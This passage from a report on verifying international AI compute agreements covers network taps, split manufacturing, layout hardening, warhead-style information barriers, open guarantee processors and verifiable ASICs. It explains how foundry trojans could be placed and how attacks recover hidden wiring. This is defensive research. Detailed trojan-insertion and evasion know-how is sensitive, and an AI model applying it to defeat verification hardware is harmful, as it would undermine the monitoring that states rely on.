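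If an American tap records a violation, China can claim the tap was doctored, and other governments could not easily tell who is right. The tap's records may be enough for the US government to act on, but a chip that both sides trusted would be more useful in a dispute.

### The process a monitor needs

A tap can use a much older process than an accelerator. The server links that Baker and colleagues describe carry about 100 gigabytes per second. A simple circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes in one byte per clock cycle, or half a gigabyte per second at 500 megahertz, so 200 copies could keep up with the link. If each needs about 20,000 logic gates, the total is four million, which would fit into a few square millimetres at 28 nanometres.

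Receiving the data is harder than hashing it. Broadcom's Tomahawk, a 28-nanometre network switch chip from 2014, handled 400 gigabytes per second in total, but spread the traffic over many fairly slow lanes. The newest links carry several times as much data per lane. A chip that receives data directly from these links probably needs a finer process than 28 nanometres, and GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre process may be enough. Power sensors and separate attestation chips can use even older processes.

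A hundred data centers like the one in the example would need 100,000 taps. If the main chip measured 25 square millimetres, a standard 300-millimetre wafer would hold about 2,600 chips, so the order would take around 40 wafers before allowing for defects. The Trusted Foundry program was designed for small orders like this, although the cost of designing the chip would be spread over few devices.

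Accredited capacity is much less adequate for two other parts of the scheme. Taps on the links between accelerators would have to handle terabytes per second. The verifier's trusted cluster also needs accelerators, and a 12-nanometre fab could at best produce something like the V100, which might be able to rerun small samples of declared work, but slowly.

### Whether China could do the same

China can probably make the main chip for a tap. The National Academies wrote in 2024 that Chinese companies had gone beyond the 10-nanometre node and produced AI chips that rivalled Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020. That comparison rests on press coverage, including a Chinese company's own claim, so it may be too generous. But a tap needs a much less capable chip, and SMIC already has orders for server networking chips. The taps would take only a few dozen wafers, so low yields or limited advanced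 capacity would matter little.

A domestic fab would not make the whole device Chinese. The National Academies say that American companies supply much of the world's chip design software and most of the manufacturing equipment. China might fear that a compromised design tool could add a trojan before the layout reached SMIC. The same concern applies to the United States, though to a lesser degree. NDIA says that trust has to begin with design tools and bought-in circuit blocks. Chinese engineers could check the tool's output with independent software for a chip as small as a tap's, but this would be far harder for an accelerator with billions of transistors.

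## Split manufacturing

A trusted fab that can't make advanced transistors may still be able to make a chip's wiring. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted fab makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a trusted fab adds the remaining wires. Staff at the untrusted fab see the logic gates but not all the connections between them, which should make it harder to work out where a trojan has to go.

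### How two fabs make one chip

The wires in a chip form a stack of metal layers, numbered upwards from M1 and connected by vias. Wires generally get thicker towards the top, so an older fab can make the upper layers.

1. The designer finishes the layout and chooses a metal layer at which to split it.
2. The untrusted fab receives only the part of the layout up to that layer. It makes the transistors and lower wires, then ships the unfinished wafers.
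3. The trusted fab lines up its masks with the wires already on the wafer and adds the remaining layers.
4. The finished chips go through testing and packaging.

The two processes have to fit together. Perez (2023), in *Security-Aware Physical Synthesis of Integrated Circuits*, explains that modern fabs deposit the metal for a wire and the via beneath it in one step, so the same fab has to make both. The untrusted fab therefore stops after a metal layer, and the trusted fab starts with a via that lands on it. The wire has to be wide enough to hold that via:

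w ≥ v + 2e.

Here w is the narrowest wire in the untrusted fab's top layer, v is the width of the trusted fab's via, and e is the margin of metal that the via needs on each side. If a via were 100 nanometres wide and needed a margin of 20, the wire would have to be at least 140 nanometres wide. (These are invented figures, and advanced processes have further rules.)

Splitting at a lower layer hides more connections but takes more work. Standard cells typically use two metal layers for their own wiring, and memory blocks use four or five, so a designer who wants to split below those layers has to redraw the cells or blocks. No company offers split manufacturing as a service, so the customer also has to combine the design rules of both fabs itself.

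Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities proposed split manufacturing around 2006 in a white paper aimed at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, later took up the idea and launched its Trusted Integrated Chips program. Perez cites three demonstrations in which researchers had chips made this way, one of them covering memory and analog blocks. Almost none of the chips were faulty, and splitting reduced performance by roughly 5 percent. These results show that two fabs can build one working chip, but researchers have argued since 2013 about whether the untrusted fab could still find its target.

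### Gates that look alike

*Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) defines a measure of how well a split hides the target. The attacker may already have the full netlist and only needs to find out which physical gate plays which role. A circuit has security level k if every gate looks the same to the untrusted fab as at least k − 1 others.

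Suppose a netlist contains four AND gates, one of which decides whether a program is privileged. If that gate is the only one of the four that feeds a register, and the fab can see the connection, the fab can identify it. If the designer moves all the wires attached to the four gates into the upper layers, the fab sees four identical gates with no connections. An attacker who alters one of them has a one-in-four chance of picking the right one.

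The attacker could also alter all four. That makes the change four times as large, and three of the alterations disturb functions the attacker wanted to leave alone. Ordinary tests would probably expose the alterations if they had no trigger. A shared trigger would keep them dormant until the attack, but they might then crash the chip.

An attacker is less likely to succeed if the trojan needs several targets. Dorschel and colleagues' attack on the Ibex processor required swapping two or three cells. If each cell belonged to a separate group of four lookalikes, the attacker would have a 1 in 16 chance of picking two cells correctly and a 1 in 64 chance of picking three.

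A mask holds several copies of a small chip, so the fab could get around this by altering a different gate in each copy. If there were four candidate gates, a quarter of the chips would have the trojan in the right place, but with 48 candidates only about 2 percent would, which is probably too few to hide a large training run.

High values of k require much more wire. When Imeson and colleagues raised k from 1 to 48 for c432, a standard test circuit of about 160 gates, the total wire length grew by 477 percent, according to Perez. Part of the reason may be that a gate's position can also reveal its identity. To prevent this, the designer has to place the gates without regard to the hidden connections, which makes the wires longer.

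### Guessing the missing wires

Layout software usually places connected gates close together, because short wires reduce area, power use and signal delay. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) describes a proximity attack, in which the attacker uses the distances between gates to guess the hidden connections.

The attack assumes a chip divided into blocks, with only the connections between blocks hidden. The attacker lists the unconnected inputs and outputs, then rules out pairs that are impossible, such as two inputs, or unlikely, such as those that would make logic feed back into itself. The attacker then joins each input to the nearest suitable output. The attack recovered an average of 96 percent of the hidden connections on a set of small test circuits.

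Later attacks make better use of the same clues. A network-flow attack solves for all the missing connections at once. It assigns each possible connection a penalty based on distance and other layout clues, then finds the complete set with the lowest total penalty. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues, 2017) reports that a 2016 attack of this kind showed most earlier protection schemes to be highly vulnerable. Other researchers train machine-learning models on layouts whose connections are known, then use them to predict which pairs in a new layout are connected.

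The table shows some of the results that Perez collected. The recovery rate is the share of hidden connections that the attack guessed correctly.

| Attack | Test circuit | Gates | Last layer the fab sees | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proximity attack | c7552 | 3,513 | Not stated | 94% |
| Network flow | c7552 | 3,513 | Not stated | 93% |
| Network flow | b18 | 94,249 | Not stated | 17% |
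| Deep neural network | c7552 | 3,513 | M3 | 72% |
| Deep neural network | c7552 | 3,513 | M1 | 11% |
| Deep neural network | b18 | 94,249 | M3 | 24% |
| Deep neural network | b18 | 94,249 | M1 | 5% |
| Machine learning | Superblue1 | 847,000 | M6 | 2% |
| Machine learning | Superblue1 | 847,000 | M4 | 3% |

The share of connections an attack recovers depends heavily on the set-up. In the network-flow study, the simpler proximity attack recovered only 42 percent of the connections in c7552, compared with 94 percent in the original work. The attacks generally do worse on larger circuits, and the neural network did much worse when the split was lower. Perez cites an analysis that concluded large circuits are safe without any extra defence.

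That conclusion may be too optimistic. For Superblue1 split at M4, the machine-learning attack's first choice was usually wrong, but its shortlist included the correct partner for about 75 percent of connections. Someone who understands the circuit could use other clues to narrow the list. Chips also contain many copies of the same block, so an attacker who works out one copy may be able to fill in the rest. Researchers haven't agreed on how useful a partly recovered netlist is.

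For an attacker inserting a trojan, accuracy on the connections near the target matters more than average accuracy across the chip. Suppose the attacker recognises one block and has to follow five hidden connections from there to the target. If each guess has a 94 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole path has a 73 percent chance of being right. At 24 percent per guess, that falls to less than 0.1 percent. Most of the test circuits contain no encryption hardware, so these results don't show how easily a fab could find the part of an attestation chip that holds the key.

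A different attack needs a finished chip. The attacker models the missing wiring as a set of switches, and a program called a SAT solver searches for settings that make the circuit behave like the real chip. Perez reports that this attack recovered circuits equivalent to the originals in every case he lists, including b18. The fab wouldn't normally have a finished chip before it makes the first wafers, but a prover would have finished chips once the monitoring devices were in its data center.

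### Defences against guessing

Rajendran and colleagues also proposed the first defence, which swaps the connection points of blocks so that the nearest point is often the wrong one to connect. They aimed for a recovered circuit that gets half its output bits wrong, because that gives the attacker the least information. This aim makes sense against someone who wants to copy the chip, but someone inserting a trojan can tolerate errors far from the part they are attacking. The swaps also did little to stop the attack, which still recovered 91 percent of the connections in c7552 after 49 swaps.

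Sengupta and colleagues measured how much a gate's position reveals about its connections, and rearranged the gates to reveal less. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2018) goes further by giving the layout software a partly randomised circuit. The software places the gates to suit the wrong connections, and the upper wiring restores the right ones. Another approach, wire lifting, moves selected connections above the split.

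| Defence | Test circuit | Recovery rate before | Recovery rate after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping connection points | c7552 | 94% | 91% | Not reported |
| Moving gates to counter network flow | b18 | 15% | 14–17% | 0.6–8% more wire |
| Rearranging gates (Sengupta and colleagues) | c7552 | 13% | Under 1% to 4% | Under 10% in speed, power and area |
| Wire lifting | c7552 | 98% | 0% | 17% more area, 9% more power |
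| Randomised circuit (Patnaik and colleagues) | c7552 | 94% | 0% | Under 10% in speed, power and area |

A recovery rate of zero means that the attacks tested at the time failed, but a later attack might use clues that nobody thought to remove. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* aims to avoid this problem by embedding secret keys in the lower layers and using the trusted fab's wiring to set their values. It gives formal proofs of security, which hold only if the attacker knows no more than the proofs assume.

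Only 15 percent of the studies Perez surveyed included a manufactured chip, so the costs in the table are mostly estimates from design software. He attributes the low share to the difficulty of finding two foundries willing to depart from their normal practice.

### Leaving no room for a trojan

Layout hardening works with a single untrusted fab. It tries to use up the space and wiring routes that a trojan would need, rather than hiding the design. The space has to contain circuitry whose removal would show up in a test or break something, because an attacker can delete ordinary filler without affecting the chip.

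Researchers at the University of Michigan, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Virginia Tech built software to measure how much room a layout leaves. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* counts the places where a given trojan would fit. Each place has to meet three conditions:

1. A gap in the layout is large enough for the trojan's cells.
2. Other wires don't completely block access to the target wire.
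3. If the trojan has to keep pace with the chip's clock, the gap is close enough to the target. The limit is three standard deviations above the chip's average wire length.

The researchers generated 60 layouts of one processor with different densities, clock speeds and signal timings. Packing the cells more tightly helped most, but some large gaps remained even at 90 percent density. They also tested a defence that fills the space around sensitive circuitry first. This reduced the possible positions for a trojan but left gaps near the edge of the layout. Even the defences that worked left tens to thousands of ways to insert a trojan. The researchers recommended crowding the wires around sensitive signals as well as filling the gaps.

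The size of the trojan makes a large difference. The analog version of A2 needs 20 sites, the small units that make up the layout grid, while its digital equivalent needs 1,444 and a key-leaking trojan needs 2,553.

*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fills the gaps with logic locking, which adds gates controlled by secret key bits. The chip works correctly only with the right key, which a trusted party loads after manufacture. A locked register may hold a value or its opposite, so an attacker at the fab can't tell whether forcing it to 1 would grant a privilege or deny it. Removing the extra gates without the key is also risky.

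Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 small designs at 45 nanometres and filled between 94 and 99 percent of each layout. Power consumption rose by about 18 percent on average, and the slowest signals were late by at most about 3 percent of a clock cycle. The group then tried to insert nine trojans into two of the designs. The better of its two versions made eight of the insertions harder, including six that became impractical because they broke too many manufacturing or timing rules.

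None of the nine trojans was A2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 20 free sites will remain even in a very dense layout, and all of their protected layouts had at least 185. A2 consists of only two cells, so it might fit even if those sites are scattered.

### The trojans that remain possible

| Trojan | Effect of hiding the upper wiring | Effect of a full, locked layout |
|---|---|---|
| Doping changes in a random number generator | Harder to find the right registers | Needs no space, but locking may hide the fixed values |
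| Swapped lookalike cells | Harder to find the right cells | Needs no space, but the effect of a swap is harder to predict |
| A2 | Harder to find the trigger wire and the privilege bit | Probably still fits |
| Key leak through the power supply | Little, if the fab recognises the encryption circuit | Large versions no longer fit |

Split manufacturing and layout hardening protect against different weaknesses. The coverage framework covers only added circuitry, partly because its designers expected ordinary tests to catch doping trojans. That expectation looks doubtful, since Becker and colleagues described how to make a doping trojan pass a random number generator's built-in self-test. Hiding the wiring could hinder this attack, because the attacker would still have to find about 224 specific flip-flops.

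Recognisable structures weaken that protection. Perez describes research in which attackers identify memory and analog blocks from their repeated patterns without seeing the upper wiring. He also considers it reasonable to assume that a fab could spot an AES circuit by its regular structure. A random number generator's noise source is often analog, so a fab might recognise and weaken it. Nobody appears to have tested this attack on a split chip, and a self-test might detect a source that had become too weak.

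Layout hardening would have made Perez's own key-leak trojan harder to insert. In his prototype, the trojans increased the occupied share of the four encryption circuits by 1 to 12 percentage points, from starting levels of 69 to 75 percent. The larger trojans would not have fitted into circuits already 95 percent full, although an attacker might have found space elsewhere on the chip.

### Accelerators and small monitoring chips

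Split manufacturing is a poor fit for current accelerators. The lowest wires on a leading-edge chip are less than 30 nanometres wide, far too narrow for an older fab's vias to land on, so the split would have to be much higher, where it hides fewer connections. Accelerators also contain a lot of memory, whose blocks use several of the lower layers. TSMC would also have to hand unfinished wafers to another company, which it has little commercial reason to do.

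Layout hardening avoids these problems because one fab makes the whole chip, but an 18 percent increase in power would be expensive across thousands of accelerators. A designer could harden only the attestation block, but the fab could still put a trojan elsewhere in the accelerator, perhaps in the circuitry that delivers firmware measurements to that block.

A separate attestation chip or tap chip is a much better candidate. It can use an older process with wider wires, and its designer can accept a 5 percent loss of speed or a large increase in wiring. Small circuits are easier to reconstruct, so the stronger defences would be worth using. But there is no reason to split a chip that the trusted fab can make by itself, and GlobalFoundries may be able to make a tap this way. Splitting would mainly be useful for a state whose own fabs are considerably older, or for a tap that has to handle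 faster links.

Secrecy is a larger problem, because the verifier would probably have to disclose the tap's design. Perez considers split manufacturing almost pointless if the attacker has the netlist. That is true of defences that rely on the attacker not knowing the circuit, but Imeson and colleagues' lookalike gates still offer protection, because the netlist doesn't reveal which physical gate is which.

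Even that protection ends when the prover gets a finished tap. The prover could take the chip apart, photograph the upper wiring and pass the photographs to an accomplice at the untrusted fab in time for the next order. The verifier could avoid this by having the fab make all the lower layers, including those for spare taps, before the prover receives the first device, which is practical for an order of only about 40 wafers. If the verifier needed more taps later, it could change the layout so that the old photographs would be of little use.

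The trusted fab sees the full design and can change any connection in the upper layers, so it could also insert a trojan by rewiring gates that the other fab made correctly. Splitting the work therefore doesn't settle whose fab both states would accept.

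## Attempts at a chip that both sides can trust

Arms control researchers have been trying since the early 1990s to build electronics that two rival states would both accept for inspecting nuclear warheads. A future treaty might require a state to dismantle some of its warheads, and an inspector would need to confirm that each one is real. The inspector could do this by measuring the gamma rays and neutrons that the plutonium or uranium inside emits, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the weapon's design.

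When a warhead is inspected, the state that owns it (the host) fears that the measuring device will leak secrets, while the inspector fears that it will give a false result. A prover and a verifier would have much the same fears about a network tap in an AI data center.

### The information barrier

An information barrier measures a warhead, analyzes the data internally and displays only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains what each side has to check first. In certification, the host looks for hidden channels that could leak data. In authentication, the inspector looks for hidden switches that would let the host change the result.

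Satisfying both sides with one device is hard. A host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine show a green light whenever it likes, as Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) explains. The inspector may therefore want to examine the machine after the measurement, but the host has reason to refuse, because the machine might still hold secret data. Kütt and Glaser concluded that no system had met both sides' requirements in thirty years of research.

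They trace the problem to distrust of the electronics. Most projects aimed for simplicity but ended up with fairly complex machines. One American system, built to support a joint initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine the results. Its successor ran Windows XP. A British and Norwegian project came closer by using a simple 8-bit microcontroller and publishing its circuit diagrams, but it still relied on modern commercial parts.

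### Choosing devices at random

Random selection can resolve part of this conflict. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices. The inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead and takes the other nine home to dismantle. The host can allow this because those nine have never been near a warhead.

If the host doctored one device, the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of using it and a nine-in-ten chance of taking it apart. If the host doctored two or more, the inspector is certain to take at least one of them apart.

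The host may want to dismantle some devices too, especially if someone else built them. With 21 devices, one could go into use and each side could take ten to dismantle. A single doctored device would have about a 5 percent chance of being used and a 48 percent chance of going to the inspector. Both sides need to take part in the random draw that assigns the devices, so that neither can steer it, and then guard the chosen device until the measurement.

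The same idea would work for network taps, and *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* applies it to batches of chips. But it only works if the inspector can recognise a device that has been tampered with, so some researchers have looked for a chip simple enough to check completely.

### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser built their prototype, IBX II, around an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, was designed in the 1970s. The prototype compares each warhead with a template, a measurement of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors could get the reference warhead by choosing one at random from a deployed missile.

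1. Gamma rays hit a crystal, and a detector turns each one into a voltage pulse. A higher pulse means a gamma ray with more energy.
2. An added circuit board converts each pulse into a number from 0 to 255, and the computer counts how often each number occurs.
3. After 262,144 pulses, which takes two to three minutes, the computer sorts the counts into 12 broad energy ranges.
4. It compares the counts for the inspected object, M, with those in the template, T:

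χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ.

If the template has 400 counts in one range and the object has 440, that range adds 40²/400, or 4, to the total. The object passes if the total is below a limit the two states have agreed on. Kütt and Glaser tested the method with laboratory radiation sources in a mock warhead and found it could detect subtle differences.

They give two reasons for trusting such old hardware. It has so little computing power that hiding a useful backdoor in it would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw that has stayed hidden and happens to defeat a device nobody had yet designed.

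The 6502 is also exceptionally well understood. It has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a replica from individual transistors. Hackaday (2018) adds that both sides can buy and inspect the equipment themselves.

The argument from age doesn't apply to the newer parts on the added boards, which include a ready-made high-voltage module and a chip that converts pulses into numbers. A trojan in the converter could falsify a measurement before it reached the trusted processor. Kütt and Glaser say that the high-voltage module could be replaced with simpler parts, and they have published the boards' circuit diagrams.

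An old label also doesn't prove that a chip is old. Companies still make the 6502, and a forger could put a modern chip in its package. The original die is about 17 square millimetres. That area would hold about 25 million logic cells at the density of the 28-nanometre chip that Puschner and colleagues examined. An inspector who opened the package would spot the difference immediately, but would then need another chip for the measurement, so random selection would still be necessary.

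The device could also leak the host's secrets without a trojan. Computers emit radio signals as they run, so the device would need shielding. The template is also secret and has to be stored somewhere. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser 2018) describes a version of the device that keeps sensitive data only on punched cards.

### Whether anyone can prove a chip clean

Nothing published since 2019 appears to have overturned Kütt and Glaser's conclusion. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) still describes checking chip designs as labor-intensive and warns that flaws introduced before manufacture can go undetected until the chip is in use.

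Mathematical proofs can show that a design has a particular property, such as never sending a key to an output. But someone has to think of every property that matters, and the proof covers the design rather than the manufactured chip. The survey examines how AI language models could speed up this work, for example by planning security tests and suggesting countermeasures. That might make reviewing a design much cheaper, but it wouldn't show that the fab had followed the design.

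A chip as simple as the 6502 can probably be checked almost completely, but it is far too slow to be a network tap. It runs at about one million clock cycles per second, so a server link that carries 100 gigabytes per second would deliver 100,000 bytes in each cycle. Such a chip could still do slower jobs, such as reading a power meter or checking whether the hashes from two taps match.

The argument for trusting old chips might be more useful than the 6502 processor itself. A verifier could build taps from networking or programmable chips made before anyone proposed monitoring AI data centers. The makers of those chips would have had no reason to add a trojan that falsifies a tap's records. They might still have added a general backdoor for spying, though, and nobody has studied these chips as thoroughly as the 6502.

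### An open processor beside the accelerator

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new chip, the guarantee processor mentioned earlier, to act as the trusted third party. The chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator, and its design would be open source so that any state could examine it. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned the work.

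1. All data and instructions going to and from the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor checks the work and encrypts outgoing data so that only the intended recipient can read it.
3. Guarantee processors on different accelerators combine their records, because a large training run uses thousands of accelerators.
4. They produce a signed statement, for example that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computing. The statement doesn't reveal the exact amount.
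5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its private key. It could also destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. A group of states could control changes to the rules, and a device that missed a required update would disable its accelerator.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) prefer a version that gives the guarantee processor direct access to the accelerator's data path, so that verification doesn't depend on the accelerator's internal workings. A cheating prover could not falsify the records with a trojan in the accelerator alone and would also have to corrupt the guarantee processor.

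How difficult that is depends on where the guarantee processor comes from.

| Location | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the accelerator chip | Hard to bypass or disconnect | Comes from the same fab |
| A separate part, such as a replacement network card | Can come from a different fab | Easier to disconnect |
| New firmware on existing chips | Quicker, with no new hardware | Outsiders can't easily check a proprietary chip |

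Petrie and Aarne see an advantage in building the guarantee processor into the accelerator. The two would share a mask, so nobody could divert some of the accelerators before the guarantee processor was added. But sharing a mask also means that one altered mask set could corrupt both.

A separate chip avoids this. Baker and colleagues also argue for separating verification hardware from AI hardware because tightening the security of an AI chip might mean delaying it or changing its whole supply chain, which its maker has little incentive to do. A separate chip can be designed for security alone, but it would need a strong enclosure so that the prover could not disconnect it and run the accelerator without it.

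Firmware has a different weakness. An attacker with physical access can sometimes make an unprotected chip accept false firmware by disturbing its power supply at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature.

### What each copy still has to prove

Publishing the guarantee processor's design would let rival states look for backdoors in it, but would not show that the chip in a particular server follows that design. bunnie studios' *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn't Solve the Trust Problem* contrasts this with open-source software, where anyone can compile the published code and check that its hash matches that of the program they downloaded.

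There is no equivalent for a chip. A signed attestation doesn't help, because a doctored chip could sign the same statement. To trust a guarantee processor, both sides would have to confirm four things:

- The published design contains no backdoor.
- The layout sent to the fab matches the design.
- The manufactured chips match the layout.
- The chips in the data center come from the batch that the two sides inspected.

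An open design helps with the first two, because each side can repeat the work with its own software. It also makes the third easier, since both sides can compare photographs of the chip with the same public layout. But it also lets staff at the fab know exactly which circuit to attack.

Openness rules out some of the defences described earlier, such as logic locking, which relies on a secret key. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* points out that such techniques reassure the chip's designer but not necessarily its user. Two rival states would have to agree on who holds the key.

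Petrie and colleagues recognise that openness isn't enough, and say that all parties would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain was secured and monitored. Petrie and Aarne also include third-party checks among their design goals. A future system would have to meet these requirements, and that depends on verifying what happens at the factory.

### Verifying the factory

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan and colleagues argue for checking the manufacturing process itself. They argue that the complexity of chipmaking and the small number of suppliers make it hard to know whether a chip is sound. Their threat model systematically lists possible attacks from design through manufacturing and highlights those with the greatest impact. That range fits the assessment by Rekhi and colleagues, who place the risk of trojans mainly in design and manufacturing, and the risk of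 someone measuring a chip's power use or emissions mainly after it enters service.

Because no single countermeasure is sufficient, Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. Microscopy, for example, could catch a layout change that production data would miss. But the layers must not share a weakness. If they all relied on the same layout file, an attacker who altered it could defeat them all.

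Checking every chip this thoroughly would be impractical, so they would match the level of assurance to each chip's importance. In the data center described earlier, the tiers might look like this:

| Part | What a trojan could do | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation chip, guarantee processor or main chip of a tap | Falsify the records that verification relies on | Open design, dismantling of random samples, fingerprints of the rest |
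| Accelerator | Misreport its own work | Production data, partial imaging, reruns on another make of chip |
| Memory or management chip | Help to change firmware | Signed firmware, comparison of parts lists |
| Power component | Mainly cause breakdowns | Ordinary quality tests |

The United States is developing a similar scale for its own custom chips. According to Rambus, recent guidance describes the first of three planned levels of assurance. The guidance supplements the existing rules on trusted suppliers in cases where those rules can't cover every stage of a chip's life.

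### A neutral body at the fab

Ilhan and colleagues suggest that neutral third parties could do the verification, using data-sharing methods that protect the companies' secrets. Such a body could keep the approved layout, compare it with the mask data, take random samples from the production line and tell both states the result.

Inspectors admitted to a fab for other reasons could also look for trojans. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes inspections to check that a fab makes only authorized designs and no more than an agreed number of chips. It also calls for checks that new AI chips contain the required governance mechanisms.

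Factory records could help link the inspected chips to those in the data center. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* proposes using the identification numbers that manufacturers store permanently in chips. If the foundry committed to its list of numbers at the time of manufacture, it could not quietly add chips later. Each company that handled a chip could also sign for it. These records would expose an unregistered substitute, but a chip with a trojan could still carry a valid number.

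Commercial secrecy raises the same problem as warhead inspection. A designer may refuse to show its accelerator's layout to a rival state, which would still want to know whether the chip matches that layout. A computer could compare the two privately and display only a pass or a fail. This computer would be an information barrier, and both sides would have to trust its electronics. An open guarantee processor or tap avoids much of this problem because less of its design needs to be secret.

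The neutral body would also have to earn trust. Crypto AG's customers valued its Swiss neutrality while the CIA secretly owned it. It would be safer if experts from both states watched the work, drew the samples together and repeated the tests in their own laboratories.

### Is it too slow, or impossible?

Skeptics can object that nobody can prove the absence of a trojan, and that even a serious attempt would take too long. Timing is a problem for guarantee processors built into accelerators. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that integrated versions would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace older accelerators in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034.

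Some researchers avoid the problem by proposing designs that need no mutually trusted chip, for example in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*.

Ilhan and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the charge of impossibility: they aim to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed", without promising proof. To decide how much to rely on a tap, a verifier needs to know roughly how likely its checks are to catch a trojan, but it doesn't need to be certain that the tap is clean. Even a moderate chance of discovery might deter a state that expected serious consequences.

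Their tiers also reduce the delay, because the most important chips can be small. One microscope would take about 39 days to image a 25-square-millimetre tap chip at the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on a 28-nanometre chip. Ten microscopes could image it in about four days. Imaging one chip would be enough to find a trojan if the fab had put a recognisable one in every copy.

If only 1 percent of the taps contained a trojan, inspecting the sample of 299 chips calculated earlier would take a hundred microscopes about four months. That is expensive, but two governments that want an agreement could do it before the taps go into service.

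Imaging provides weaker assurance for accelerators, which take much longer to image. No detection rates have been published for manufacturing processes as fine as theirs, so a verifier can't measure how much to trust an accelerator.

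## Verification built from chips that neither side trusts

Joint inspection tries to establish that a chip has no trojans. Researchers who assume that some chips will contain trojans instead design the system so that a trojan does little harm. A trusted chip can check an untrusted chip's work, several chips can each hold part of a key, or each state can monitor what the other's chip sends. All of these designs still require somebody to trust some component, so it matters who made that component.

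### A slow chip that checks a fast one

An ASIC is a chip designed for a single application. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) considers a government that has only old fabs and must order fast chips from a foundry it distrusts. The government could do all its computing on domestic chips, but these can perform far worse. India's domestic process at the time was 800 nanometres, about 100 million times worse than the state of the art, measured by chip area times energy use. The government could also order the same chip from two foundries and compare the outputs, but this gives no assurance if the foundries collude, which Wahby and colleagues thought quite possible with so few top-end fabs.

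They propose a fast chip that does the computation and also proves that its result is right. A slow chip from a trusted fab checks the proof. (They call these chips the prover and the verifier, but here those words mean the two states.) The computation has to consist of layers of additions and multiplications, and the check works backwards through them:

1. The fast chip computes every layer and sends its output.
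2. The checking chip uses random numbers to condense the output into one value.
3. The fast chip answers random challenges about how that value follows from the layer before. Its answers have to fit together, and they leave one new value to check, which concerns the earlier layer.
4. The two chips repeat this until the remaining value depends only on the input. The checking chip knows the input, so it can calculate that value itself.

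If the output is wrong, the fast chip has to keep giving false answers that fit together without knowing the next challenge. The chance that the checking chip accepts a wrong output is less than

(log₂ m + 5d · log₂ w) / p,

where m is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, w the number of operations in each layer and p a large prime number used in the arithmetic. With 20 layers of 1,024 operations, 1,024 outputs and a p of about 2^61, the chance is below 1 in 10^15. This holds however powerful the fast chip is.

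Running that example directly takes about 20,000 operations. The checking chip's work grows mainly with the number of inputs and outputs, here about 2,000. Producing the proof takes the most work. In earlier proof systems, it took at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Wahby and colleagues chose a protocol that suits hardware, and they rely on the gap between old and new fabs to offset the overhead. By their scaling rule, making features a tenth of the size cuts a circuit's area by a factor of 100 and its energy use by a factor of 1,000.

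The scheme outperforms doing all the work on a trusted chip when the two fabs' technologies are more than a decade apart and the computation has tens of thousands of suitable operations. The comparison below counts the energy, area and speed of both chips together.

| Computation | Result |
|---|---|
| Number theoretic transform (a relative of the Fourier transform), 1,024 points | About equal |
| The same transform, larger sizes | 2 to 3 times better |
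| Several hundred elliptic-curve multiplications at once | About 2 times better |

Even in these cases, checking takes far more resources than trusting the fast chip. The results come from complete design code and detailed modelling, not from manufactured chips.

The earlier calculations also leave out a large amount of computation, as Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*. The checking chip needs precomputed numbers for its challenges, and preparing one set takes at least 12 operations for every operation in the circuit. A trusted machine has to do this work, and the operator periodically receives the numbers on a hard drive. Several devices could share the same numbers to reduce the work per device, but a fast chip that learned the challenges in advance could cheat, so the fast chips must not be able to communicate with each other.

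The method suits few of the jobs in an AI agreement. Hashing network traffic consists mostly of operations on single bits, which the protocol handles badly. AI models consist largely of additions and multiplications, which suit it better, but the protocol needs exact arithmetic and accelerators round their results. A proof also shows only that a declared result is right, not that the accelerator did nothing else, so a trojan that leaks a key while giving correct results would pass.

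The scheme fails completely if both chips come from the same fab, because a doctored checking chip could accept anything. The scheme's main advantage is that the checking chip can be old and simple, so the verifier can get one from many more places.

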